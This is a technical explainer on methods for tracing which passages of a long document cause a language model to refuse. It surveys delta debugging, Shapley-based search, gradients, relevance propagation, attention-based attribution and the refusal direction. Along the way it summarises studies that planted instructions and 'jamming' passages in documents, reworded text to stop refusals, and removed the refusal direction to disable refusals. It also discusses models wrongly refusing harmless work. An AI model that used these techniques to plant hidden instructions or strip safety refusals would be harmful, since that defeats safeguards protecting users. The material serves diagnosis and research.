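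Zhou and colleagues also tried DDOR on the coding assistant Aider, running GPT-5 mini. Aider refused 191 of 482 harmless programming requests written around fragments from the earlier searches. Rewording the fragments stopped it from refusing 121 of those 191 requests, or 63%.

### What a minimal fragment explains

A 1-minimal fragment is a sufficient trigger, because the system refuses it without the rest of the document. But the document may contain other triggers. The web page that crashed Mozilla contained several `<SELECT>` tags, and ddmin returned only one. Zeller and Hildebrandt recommend fixing the first cause, testing again and repeating the search if the crash continues. In the either-trigger case, the manager would delete passage 12, see that the system still refuses, and run the search again to find passage 5. This takes about 14 tests, including a final one to confirm that deleting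 both passages ends the refusal.

The fragment may also cause a refusal for a different reason than the original document did. Zeller and Hildebrandt had a similar problem with a text-formatting program that crashed when they fed it 1,000 random characters. Their algorithm reduced the input to two characters, but those two caused a different crash. When they required the program to crash in the same place as before, 60 characters remained.

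An investigator can similarly accept a refusal only if its policy category matches that of the original, although the category is too broad to help much with the laboratory report. The investigator can also replace the fragment with neutral text in the full document. If the model stops refusing, the fragment was necessary as well as sufficient. If it still refuses, the document may have another trigger, or the fragment may be irrelevant to the original refusal.

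A fragment that a model refuses on its own often doesn't cause a refusal in a new context. The search selected DDOR fragments because models refused them without any surrounding text. When Zhou and colleagues put one of these fragments into each of 352 new harmless prompts, Qwen3-30B refused only 30% of the prompts.

Classifiers can also give the same output after the part of the input that should justify it is gone. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, used delta debugging on neural networks that detect security flaws in code. They kept shortening each program while the network still classified it as vulnerable, then used a separate tool to check whether the original flaw remained. The networks had detected more than 90% of the flawed programs, but this figure fell below 60% when a detection counted only if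 the shortened program still contained the flaw.

Suneja and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned to react to irrelevant features of the code. But a network may also have used the real flaw in the full program and reacted to something else in the short extract. Minimization alone can't distinguish these explanations.

The minimal text can also differ between models. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, used ddmin to shorten an example that showed six models how to perform a logic task. They removed an average of 65% of its characters, with a range of 38% to 87%. They then gave each model the examples shortened for the other five. At temperature zero, 8 of the 30 combinations produced no valid output. A fragment that makes one model refuse may likewise have no effect on another.

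### How errors accumulate

Each test determines what text the search examines next, so one wrong verdict can make the final result wrong. If each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all seven tests in the single-trigger case are right only 48% of the time. Running each test five times and taking the majority verdict raises this to about 94%, but requires 35 requests. For the 20 tests in the both-triggers case, the chance that all are right is 12% without voting and 84% with it, and voting requires 100 requests.

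Some errors do more damage than others. Suppose that in the first test of the single-trigger case, the system refuses passages 9–16 by chance. The search then discards passages 1–8, including the trigger. If every later verdict is right, the search can't remove anything else, and after 15 tests it returns passages 9–16, none of which causes the refusal.

Now suppose the first verdict is right but the second is wrong, so the system answers when given passages 1–8. The search keeps the whole report and tries smaller blocks. It still finds passage 5, but takes 11 tests rather than seven.

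An investigator can save requests by repeating only the tests that would lead the search to discard text. Alfageeh and colleagues did this by retesting each shortened example that seemed to work and accepting it only if it worked again. With a 10% error rate, requiring two refusals reduces the chance of a mistaken removal from 10% to 1%. It also raises the chance of missing a real refusal from 10% to 19%, but a miss usually leads to extra tests or leftover text rather than a lost trigger.

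The refusal judge can also cause the more damaging kind of error. In the check of Qwen3Guard, 3% of its refusal labels were wrong. At that rate, a search that discards text four times has about an 11% chance of relying on at least one wrong label. Repeating the test may not help if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

Verdicts may also become less stable as the search proceeds, because it removes text until the system barely refuses what remains. Majority votes help least on such borderline inputs.

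### Searching long documents in groups

Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM to find several influential passages in a long document. The user chooses how many passages to look for, *K*, and the program proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the document into halves, then quarters and so on, until there are more than *K* groups.
2. Score each group with a method such as Shapley values.
3. Keep the *K* groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
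4. Divide the remaining groups in half and return to step 2. Stop when each group is a single passage.

With *K* = 2, TracLLM starts with four groups of four passages from the laboratory report. In both the either-trigger and both-triggers cases, the two groups containing passages 5 and 12 each have a Shapley value of ½, and the others have zero. The program keeps the two highest-scoring groups and repeats the process with pairs and then single passages. With exact Shapley values, this takes 38 different tests and costs about 37 cents. The last round tests passages 5 and 12 separately and together, so the investigator can also tell the two cases apart.

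Wang and colleagues proved that TracLLM finds every relevant passage if *K* is large enough and the output appears either exactly when all the relevant passages are present or exactly when at least one is. These alternatives match the both-triggers and either-trigger cases. The proof doesn't cover mixtures, such as a refusal caused either by passage 5 alone or by passages 12 and 14 together. It also assumes exact Shapley values, whereas the program estimates them from random orders.

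To test the method, Wang and colleagues planted instructions in long documents to make Llama 3.1 8B give wrong answers. The program then had to find the 100-word passages that contained the instructions. The table gives results for documents averaging about 11,000 words, each with five planted instructions. Every method selected five passages. Precision is the share of selected passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of passages with planted text that the method found.

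| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-one-in | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Shapley values, five random orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |

Leave-one-out did badly because the planted instructions were redundant. Keep-one-in matched TracLLM because each instruction was enough by itself, and it took about one-hundredth of the time. Shapley values also matched TracLLM when Wang and colleagues used 20 random orders, but this took 31 minutes per document.

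In a test with GPT-4o-mini where two planted passages worked only together, however, keep-one-in found 14% of the relevant passages and TracLLM found 95%. An investigator could therefore begin with keep-one-in, which reads the document about once in total, and use TracLLM if the system doesn't refuse any passage alone.

TracLLM can miss triggers if there are more than *K* of them. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest removing the passages it finds, checking whether the output changes, and running the program again if it doesn't. With ten planted instructions and *K* = 5, this took an average of 2.11 runs and found 80% of the relevant passages.

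The test most similar to a refusal used "jamming" passages, which outsiders can plant in a document collection to stop a model from answering. Each question had three such passages, and TracLLM included all three among the five it selected. After their removal, the model no longer withheld its answers. It had withheld them for reasons such as insufficient information rather than safety, and the passages had been written specifically to cause this. An accidental trigger in a real document may have a weaker effect and be harder to find.

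## What do gradients show?

Removal and halving test many altered versions of a document. A gradient instead estimates how every token affects the refusal score, using one forward and one backward pass through the model. But it describes only the effect of very small changes to the input, so it can be zero for a passage that is enough to cause a refusal. Some methods address this by averaging gradients from several inputs, and others by changing the rules of the backward pass.

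### How a gradient scores a token

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers. Suppose that increasing one of these numbers by 0.001, while keeping everything else the same, raises the refusal score by 0.002. The slope for that number is the change in the score divided by the change in the number, which is 2. If the score had fallen by 0.002, the slope would be −2. A token's gradient is the list of slopes for all the numbers in its embedding.

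A program can compute the gradients of all the tokens at once, without trying these changes one at a time. The model's calculation is a long chain of simple steps, each with a known slope. The program runs the model, then works backward from the score, combining the slopes.

The next step is to turn each token's list of slopes into one number, called a saliency score. Let *xᵢ* be the embedding of token *i* and *gᵢ* its gradient, each with *d* numbers. The gradient norm adds up the sizes of the slopes and ignores their signs:

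GN(*i*) = |*gᵢ*₁| + |*gᵢ*₂| + … + |*gᵢd*|

This version is the L1 norm. The L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, and *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) used both. Input times gradient multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds the results:

I×G(*i*) = *xᵢ*₁*gᵢ*₁ + *xᵢ*₂*gᵢ*₂ + … + *xᵢd* *gᵢd*

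Suppose a token had a two-number embedding, (0.5, −1), and the gradient (2, 1). Its L1 gradient norm would be 3, but its input times gradient would be 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0. The norm measures how sensitive the score is to the token, but not whether the token favours a refusal or an answer. Input times gradient estimates how far the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. It keeps the sign, so opposite effects can cancel, as they do here.

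### Two small functions

Two simple functions can represent the laboratory report, one for redundant triggers and one for joint triggers. Let *a* and *b* be the strengths of passages 5 and 12, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present).

In the either-trigger case, the refusal score is min(1, *a* + *b*), the smaller of 1 and *a* + *b*. With both passages present, *a* + *b* is 2 and the score is 1. Lowering either *a* or *b* to 0.999 leaves the score at 1, so both slopes are zero. Gradient norm and input times gradient therefore give both passages 0, although each alone is enough to cause a refusal. This problem is called saturation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a similar small network to show that gradients and single removals both miss such inputs.

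In the both-triggers case, the refusal score is max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). With both passages present, the refusal score is 1, and lowering either strength by 0.001 lowers it by 0.001. Both slopes are therefore 1, so input times gradient gives each passage a score of 1. The two passage scores add up to 2, twice the refusal score.

Both functions have a kink, where the slope changes abruptly, at *a* + *b* = 1. The complete report is past the kink, so its slopes are clear. Near the kink, a tiny change in the input can greatly change the saliency scores. In the both-triggers case with *a* = *b* = 0.49, the refusal score and both saliency scores are 0. With *a* = *b* = 0.51, the refusal score is only 0.02, but input times gradient gives each passage a score of 0.51.

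### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids relying on the slope at a single point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline that stands for "no input" and move in a straight line to the real input. They average the slopes along the way and multiply by the total change in the input:

IG(*i*) = (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ*] dα

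Here *F* is the refusal score, *x* is the real input and *x*′ is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from *x*′ to *x*. The fraction with the ∂ symbols is the slope, and the integral is its average along the path. The formula gives a score for each number in a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum of these.

The scores have a property called completeness:

Σ IG(*i*) = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)

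If the refusal score is 0.95 for the report and 0.05 for the baseline, the token scores add up to 0.90.

For the two small functions, the path starts with both passages absent and increases *a* and *b* together. In the either-trigger case, both slopes are 1 until the path reaches the kink at *a* = *b* = ½, then 0. In the both-triggers case, they are 0 until that point, then 1. Each slope averages ½ along the path in both cases, so each passage scores ½.

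| Case | Refusal score | Input times gradient | Leave-one-out | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-trigger | min(1, *a* + *b*) | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Both-triggers | max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Input times gradient resembles leave-one-out because both measure the effect of changing the complete document. Integrated gradients resembles Shapley values because both build the document up from nothing. Like Shapley values, integrated gradients can't distinguish the two cases by itself. Adding input times gradient would distinguish them in this example, though a real model's scores are much less clear-cut.

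Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ because Shapley values are calculated by adding whole passages one at a time, while integrated gradients strengthens them all together. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(*a*, *b*) with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole score to *a*, because *a* is smaller along the whole path, while Shapley values attribute ½ to each input. If *a* and *b* were the strengths of two passages, an investigator using integrated gradients would conclude that the stronger one had no effect, although deleting it would reduce the score to zero.

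### Choosing a refusal score

Computing useful gradients requires a score that changes smoothly with the embeddings. A 0/1 verdict is unsuitable because its slope is zero almost everywhere. A judge's label for a finished response has the same problem, because the model writes whole tokens and a tiny change in an embedding usually leaves the text the same. Investigators can use the probability of a refusal opening, the margin between refusal and compliance openings, or a classifier's unsafe score before it is converted to a verdict.

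A margin helps to separate the decision to refuse from the choice of words. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, show this with GPT-2's completion of "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Input times gradient gives its highest score to the last word, "from", which helps explain the "-ing" ending but not the choice of verb. They therefore take the gradient of a difference:

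*gᵢ** = gradient of (score of "barking" − score of "crying")

This version shows that "dog" favours "barking" over "crying". For refusals, the comparison could be between "I" and "Here".

Yin and Neubig tested whether the scores identified the words that determine correct grammar. The contrastive versions usually beat random scores, but the ordinary versions didn't always. The contrastive versions' advantage was generally greater when the important word was farther from the prediction. That is encouraging for long documents, but the test used single sentences and two old models.

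Changing a score's scale, such as from log-odds to probability, matters less than changing what the score measures. At a refusal probability of 0.9999, the gradients of the probability are about one ten-thousandth as large as those of the log-odds. This factor is the same for every token, so gradient norm and input times gradient rank the tokens in the same order on both scales. Integrated gradients can rank them differently because the factor changes along the path from the baseline to the input.

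*EVOREFUSE* (2025) applied gradients to refusals by Llama-3.1-8B. It scored each word by the absolute gradient of the loss on a refusal. This loss is lower when the model assigns the refusal a higher probability. In a request for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode with flavor", the words "dangerous" and "explode" had the highest scores. When they were replaced with "bold" and "burst", the model answered, and the highest scores moved to words such as "recipe" and "cake".

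The replacement is better evidence than the gradient scores because it changed the outcome. But it changed two words at once, so it doesn't show whether either word alone was enough to cause the refusal. The scores are also absolute values, so they don't show whether a word favours refusing or answering. The prompts came from a program designed to provoke mistaken refusals, partly by adding sensitive words, so such words were likely to stand out. The published examples in the main comparison were at most 16 words long. *Beyond Over-Refusal* likewise used integrated gradients on short prompts, so neither study shows how well gradients find a trigger in a long document.

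### Choosing a baseline and the number of steps

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every embedding is zero. This baseline doesn't correspond to any real text, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Input times gradient also implicitly uses a zero baseline.

The baseline should have a refusal score close to zero. If the model refuses the baseline too, there may be no difference in score to explain. For example, suppose the baseline for the either-trigger case omits passage 5 but keeps passage 12. The refusal score is 1 at both ends of the path, and both passages get an attribution of 0.

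For a translation model, Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. An investigator can similarly keep the user's instruction and the markers that separate turns, and replace only the laboratory report.

A neutral document of the same length is another possible baseline, but it can hide the influence of words it shares with the report. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates integrated gradients into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated slopes. If the same token appears at the same position in both documents, the distance is zero, so the token scores zero however large the slopes are.

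Averaging the results over several neutral baseline documents makes the scores depend less on the choice of any one baseline. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness still holds in a modified form, in which the scores add up to the document's refusal score minus the average refusal score of the baselines.

Programs approximate the integral by measuring slopes at a limited number of points. With *m* steps, Sundararajan and colleagues use the points α = 1/*m*, 2/*m*, …, 1. In the either-trigger case, one step measures the slope only at the complete report and gives each passage 0, as input times gradient does. Five steps give each passage 0.40, and 25 steps give 0.48.

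By completeness, these scores should add up to 1, so their total is a check on the calculation. They add up to 0.80 with five steps and 0.96 with 25. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for the translation model. A correct total doesn't show that the baseline was suitable or that the highest-scoring passage is the trigger.

### From token scores to passage scores

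Gradients score tokens, but the quality manager wants to know which passage to change. A passage's score could be the sum, mean or maximum of its token scores, and the choice can change which passage scores highest.

Suppose passage 5 has 60 tokens, five of which name bacterial strains and score 2 each. Passage 9, about the needle accident, is harmless but has 900 tokens. A three-token heading contains one token with a score of 1. Every other token scores 0.02, which is noise.

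| Span | Tokens | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 5 | 60 | 11.1 | 0.19 | 2 |
| Passage 9 | 900 | 18.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Heading | 3 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 1 |

The sum ranks passage 9 first because 900 small scores outweigh five large ones. The mean ranks the heading first because the heading has so few other tokens. The maximum ranks passage 5 first, but a single noisy token elsewhere could have changed the result. Dividing the report into spans of equal length removes the advantage of longer spans and makes the sum and mean rank the spans identically.

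Long inputs make this problem worse. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) found that in prompts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, the relevant text received only about 1–4% of the total gradient score. If every token had the same score, its share would have been about 1–3%. Because most of the score goes to irrelevant text, a long harmless passage can easily have the highest sum.

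A passage's total also depends on whether the sum keeps each word's sign. If the strain names add 2 to the refusal score and the words "quality control" subtract 2, a signed sum gives the passage 0, while a sum of absolute values gives it 4. The signed sum measures the passage's net effect and preserves completeness. The absolute sum shows that the passage contains influential words, but small positive and negative errors no longer cancel, so it favours long spans even more.

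### Time, memory and access

Input times gradient takes about as long as two ordinary runs of the model. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) timed several methods on movie reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Reading the attention scores took 0.31 seconds per review, input times gradient 0.63, and integrated gradients 6.45. Value zeroing, which runs the model many times, took 45.2 seconds.

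For the laboratory report, integrated gradients with 100 steps would take about as much computation as 200 ordinary runs. Leave-one-out needs 16 runs to score the passages, but 4,000 to score every token. Integrated gradients therefore saves computation only when the investigator wants a detailed search.

Memory is a greater problem for long inputs. A backward pass normally needs the intermediate results that the model computed for every token. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on inputs of 8,192 tokens, about twice the length of the laboratory report, used a total of 292.8 GB of memory across eight graphics chips. Scoring tokens needs less memory because it doesn't update the model's weights.

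Running the backward pass through only 2,000 of the 8,192 positions saved 68.4 GB of memory, or 23%. An investigator could do the same, but the scores would miss any influence that passes through the skipped positions. Programs can also discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed, which saves memory but takes longer.

More elaborate methods also measure how the gradients change, which can reveal interactions between tokens. The method in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) took 1,230 seconds to process 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens. Splitting each input into overlapping windows reduced this to 690 seconds but lowered a measure of explanation quality from 0.58 to 0.54. Splitting can also miss an interaction between distant triggers, such as passages 5 and 12, if no window contains both.

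All of these methods require access to the model's weights, so the quality manager can't use them.

### Relevance propagation

Gradients are often noisy in deep networks. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) traced much of the problem in transformers, the networks behind most language models, to attention and LayerNorm. LayerNorm rescales a token's internal activations to a standard size, so doubling them all barely changes its output. The input-times-gradient scores for that step therefore add up to about zero, even if the model's answer depends heavily on that step.

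Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) changes the backward pass to reduce this noise. It treats the output score as a quantity of relevance and divides it among the inputs to each layer, working backward to the tokens. In the simplest rule, each input receives a share in proportion to its contribution:

*Rᵢ* = *R* × *xᵢwᵢ* / (*x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + …)

Here *R* is the relevance of a neuron, *xᵢ* is one of its inputs and *wᵢ* is the weight on that input. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contribute 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. The rule adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes LRP as input times a modified gradient, which can be computed in one backward pass.

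Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT also needs only one backward pass, but it compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline. In both small functions, *a* + *b* rises from 0 to 2 while the refusal score rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT therefore gives each passage ½, as integrated gradients does.

Attention needs its own rule because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input: the attention weight, which controls how much one token draws on another, and the value, which is the information it takes from that token. CP-LRP, the version by Ali and colleagues, treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the values. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide the relevance between the two. They reported more faithful explanations than other methods on models including Llama 2, using roughly the compute of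 one backward pass. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier versions ignored information about each token's position in the text, which breaks conservation.

AttnLRP's scores can also depend on the order of a calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. AttnLRP divides the score equally at each multiplication, so 2, 3 and 4 get 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 and 4 first. In either order, leave-one-out gives each number 24 and integrated gradients gives each 8.

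You and colleagues also compared token scores with leave-one-out on BERT, a small language model from 2018 that they had trained to classify movie reviews. On single sentences, the average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and close to zero for integrated gradients. On longer reviews, CP-LRP's advantage over AttnLRP almost disappeared (0.26 versus 0.25).

Poor agreement with leave-one-out doesn't necessarily mean a method is worse. You et al. also removed tokens in order of their scores and measured how well each method separated important tokens from unimportant ones. On the longer reviews, AttnLRP scored 6.36 and CP-LRP 6.75, while leave-one-out scored only 3.14. Long reviews often express the same opinion several times, so leave-one-out may have missed redundant words, as it does in the either-trigger case.

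## What do attention weights and internal signals show?

A model computes attention weights and internal activations as it processes a document, so collecting them takes little extra computation. They show how information moves inside the model. But they are often largest somewhere other than the trigger, because the model combines information from the whole input before it refuses.

### How attention works

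In each layer of a language model, every token collects information from itself and from the tokens before it. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value. The raw attention score between token *i* and an earlier token *j* compares the query of *i* with the key of *j*:

*sᵢⱼ* = (*qᵢ* · *kⱼ*) / √*d*

Here *d* is the length of the lists, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into weights that add up to 1:

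*aᵢⱼ* = exp(*sᵢⱼ*) / Σ exp(*sᵢₖ*), summed over every token *k* that *i* can draw on

Token *i* receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. An attention head does this calculation. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so every pair of tokens has 1,024 attention weights. The simplest way to score a passage is to average the weights from the response to the passage over all the heads.

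### Why raw attention misleads

Attention heads have different functions, so averaging their weights mixes the useful heads with the rest. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, answers a question about a football player's shortest field goal. One head put heavy weight on the distances of his three field goals. Two others put heavy weight on text that seemed unrelated, and the average over all heads was highest for an apparently arbitrary token.

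Attention also collects on tokens with little meaning of their own, called attention sinks. The first token of the input is often one. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *AttnTrace* that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, such as periods. They suspect the model uses these tokens to gather information about the sentence. If so, a heavy weight on a period could mean its sentence matters, but it wouldn't identify the word responsible.

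An attention weight shows how strongly a head draws on a token, but not what the head copies from it. Suppose a head gives a period a weight of 0.9 and the name of a bacterial strain a weight of 0.1. If the period's value would add 0.1 to the refusal score at full weight and the strain name's value would add 5, the strain name contributes more despite its smaller weight (0.5 versus 0.09). In later layers, a token's value also includes information from earlier text, so attention to passage 7 may bring in information from passage 5.

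Redundant triggers compete for attention because the weights have to add up to 1. Suppose one token in passage 5 has a raw score of 10 and 999 other tokens have a score of 0. The first token gets 96% of the attention. If a token in passage 12 also scores 10, each gets 49%. Wang and colleagues call this dispersion and prove a limit on the largest weight among *m* tokens that could each produce the response:

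largest weight ≤ 1 / [1 + (*m* − 1) exp(−‖*q*‖ √(2*m*λ/*d*))]

‖*q*‖ is the length of the query vector, and λ measures how much the tokens' keys differ. If the keys are identical, λ is zero and the limit is 1/*m*, which is ½ for two triggers.

In the either-trigger case, dispersion is still a smaller problem than leave-one-out's scores of zero for both passages. But a model could also divide its attention between passages 5 and 12 in the both-triggers case, so the weights don't show whether one passage would be enough.

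### AT2 learns which heads to use

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head:

1. Collect 2,000 examples, each with an input and the model's response.
2. Hide a random selection of the input's tokens from the model's attention, with a 50% chance for each token, and compute the probability of the original response. Repeat this 32 times per example.
3. Choose one coefficient for each head so that the combined attention scores predict the effects of these removals as well as possible.

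The score of passage *i* is then

AT2(*i*) = Σ θ*ₕ* *Aₕ*(*i*), summed over all heads *h*

where θ*ₕ* is the coefficient of head *h*, and *Aₕ*(*i*) is the attention that the head gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the response.

Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new document requires no removals. On Llama-3.1-8B, scoring took less than half as long as one ordinary run, even when the program had to recompute the attention weights, which fast implementations of attention often don't store. Compared with using ContextCite at 32 runs per document, training saves computation overall after about 2,000 documents.

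Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on news summaries, questions about supplied texts, and the link between a model's reasoning and its final answer. It consistently beat gradient norms and average attention, and roughly matched linear models fitted to each document by repeatedly removing parts of it. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

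None of these tests involved safety refusals, which may depend on different heads. A developer could train AT2 on refused documents and use a refusal score instead of the probability of the original response. This would identify spans, but AT2 would have the same limitation as the linear models it approximates, whose weights for passages 5 and 12 are the same whether either passage alone triggers a refusal or both are needed.

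### AttnTrace samples the document

AttnTrace doesn't need training. It addresses sinks and dispersion separately:

1. Draw a random 40% of the passages.
2. Give the model these passages, the instruction and the original response.
3. Score each passage by the average attention to its five highest-scoring tokens.
4. Repeat this 30 times and average the scores.

Using only the top tokens stops long stretches of unimportant text from lowering a passage's score. Sampling separates redundant triggers. Each sample of the laboratory report has six passages, and a sample that includes passage 5 has only a one-in-three chance of also including passage 12. In the other samples, attention isn't divided between the two.

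The published formula divides by the total number of samples, including those that left the passage out. A passage can therefore score higher just because the program happened to draw it more often. On average, the program draws each passage about 11 times out of 30, and two or three more or fewer is common.

Wang and colleagues, who also developed TracLLM, tested AttnTrace on the same long documents with five planted instructions. They also used questions from the HotpotQA dataset, each with 50 passages, five of which contained planted false information. Each method selected five passages.

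| Method | Planted instructions: precision | Recall | Seconds | Planted false information: precision and recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 3 | 0.66 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

AttnTrace's recall of 0.81 is close to the maximum possible. Some planted instructions crossed a boundary between passages, so about six passages per document contained planted text, but AttnTrace selected only five.

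AT2 did worse than plain averaging on the false information. Wang and colleagues suggest that the important attention heads vary between tasks. If so, coefficients learned from ordinary questions may not explain refusals well.

AttnTrace also found planted passages that worked only together. In the test with planted instructions, it found 98% of them, the same share as TracLLM, but took 21 seconds rather than TracLLM's 389. Both methods found all three of the "jamming" passages that stopped a model from answering.

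Outsiders can't see the attention weights of closed models, so Wang and colleagues ran each response through Llama 3.1 8B and used Llama's attention instead. This method found 87% to 92% of the planted instructions behind wrong answers from six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5. It probably worked because the planted text contained the wrong answer, so any model could link the two. If the quality manager ran the laboratory report and the refusal notice through Llama, its attention would show only which passages Llama connects with the notice.

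### AtMan turns attention down

Average attention, AT2 and AttnTrace read attention weights, while *AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) changes them. It multiplies all the raw attention scores for one token by 0.1, in every head and layer, and measures how much less likely the target output becomes. It repeats this for every token. In the paper's example, "Ben likes to eat burgers and", the word "burgers" had the most influence on the prediction "fries".

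For the 4,000-token laboratory report, this takes about 4,000 runs. It avoids a backward pass, which can almost double the memory a model needs.

Multiplying a token's raw attention score by 0.1 weakens attention to it only if the score is positive. A score of −4 becomes −0.4, which makes exp(*s*) about 37 times larger, so the token may receive more attention than before.

Suppressing one token at a time misses redundant information for the same reason as leave-one-out, so AtMan can also suppress tokens with similar embeddings together. In the either-trigger case, passages 5 and 12 name the same bacterial strains, so suppressing a name in passage 5 would also suppress it in passage 12, and the refusal score could fall. Grouping tokens this way wouldn't help if two triggers used unrelated words.

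Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan on questions about short texts and on descriptions of images, and reported that it did better than gradient methods on several measures. In one example with three questions about a text, AtMan highlighted all of the labelled answer to one question, part of the answer to another and none of the answer to the third.

### Attention Bias Optimization

Zhang and colleagues add a number to each token's raw attention scores, which always changes them in the intended direction. They gave a model three statements, each with a different password, and asked for the password. The model initially favoured the first one. As they increased the number added to the second statement's scores, the probability of its password rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer changed.

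Their method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), searches for a bias α*ᵢ* for every token *i*. The same bias applies in all heads and layers. The search minimizes

−log *p*(target output, given the biases) + λ Σ σ(α*ᵢ*)

The first term rewards biases that make the target output more likely. The second is a penalty, in which σ maps each bias to a value between 0 and 1 and λ sets the strength. The final biases are the tokens' saliency scores. Adding the same amount to every bias leaves the attention weights unchanged, so only the differences between biases are meaningful.

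ABO measures whether extra attention to a token would make the output more likely, which may not match the effect of removing the token. If a model already refuses with probability 0.9999, more attention to passage 5 can hardly raise that probability. The first term is then close to zero, so the penalty largely determines the scores. Measuring the margin between refusal and compliance openings instead would leave more room for change.

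ABO put more of its score on relevant text than seven other methods did in the stress test published with it. In a task closer to finding triggers, Zhang and colleagues used ABO to look for words that led Mistral-7B to produce toxic text, then replaced those words with spaces. This lowered an automatic toxicity score from 0.53 to 0.24, compared with 0.28 when AT2 chose the words. They also corrected 45 of 50 mistaken answers to math problems by adding attention bias to a word the model had overlooked. They chose those words by hand, so the result shows that attention affects the answer but doesn't show that ABO can find the right word.

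The table compares the computation for the laboratory report, taking a backward pass as equal to one ordinary run.

| Method | Training, in ordinary runs | Runs per report | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT2 | 64,000 | Less than 1 | Questions, summaries and reasoning |
| AttnTrace | None | About 11 | Planted instructions and false information |
| AtMan | None | About 4,000 | Questions about text, and images |
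| ABO | None | 100–400 | Finding a hidden message, toxic words |

Most of these tests used responses that repeat or depend closely on words in the input, but a refusal such as "I can't help with that" repeats nothing from the laboratory report. The model may also have gathered the relevant information in other tokens before it begins to respond, so the refusal's tokens may have low attention weights on the trigger.

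### The refusal direction

As a model processes a token, it updates a list of thousands of numbers called the residual stream. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The refusal direction is a direction in that space along which refused and answered prompts tend to differ.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual calculation. Researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, record the activations at one token position, and subtract one average from the other:

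*r* = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

They then scale *r* to a length of 1. The projection of an activation *x* onto it is *x* · *r*, which measures how far the activation points in the refusal direction. Researchers test the direction by adding a multiple of *r* to the activations, or by removing it:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*) *r*

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found that adding the direction made a range of open models refuse, and removing it stopped them from refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* argues that one direction isn't enough, and calculates a separate one for each group of prompts it studies.

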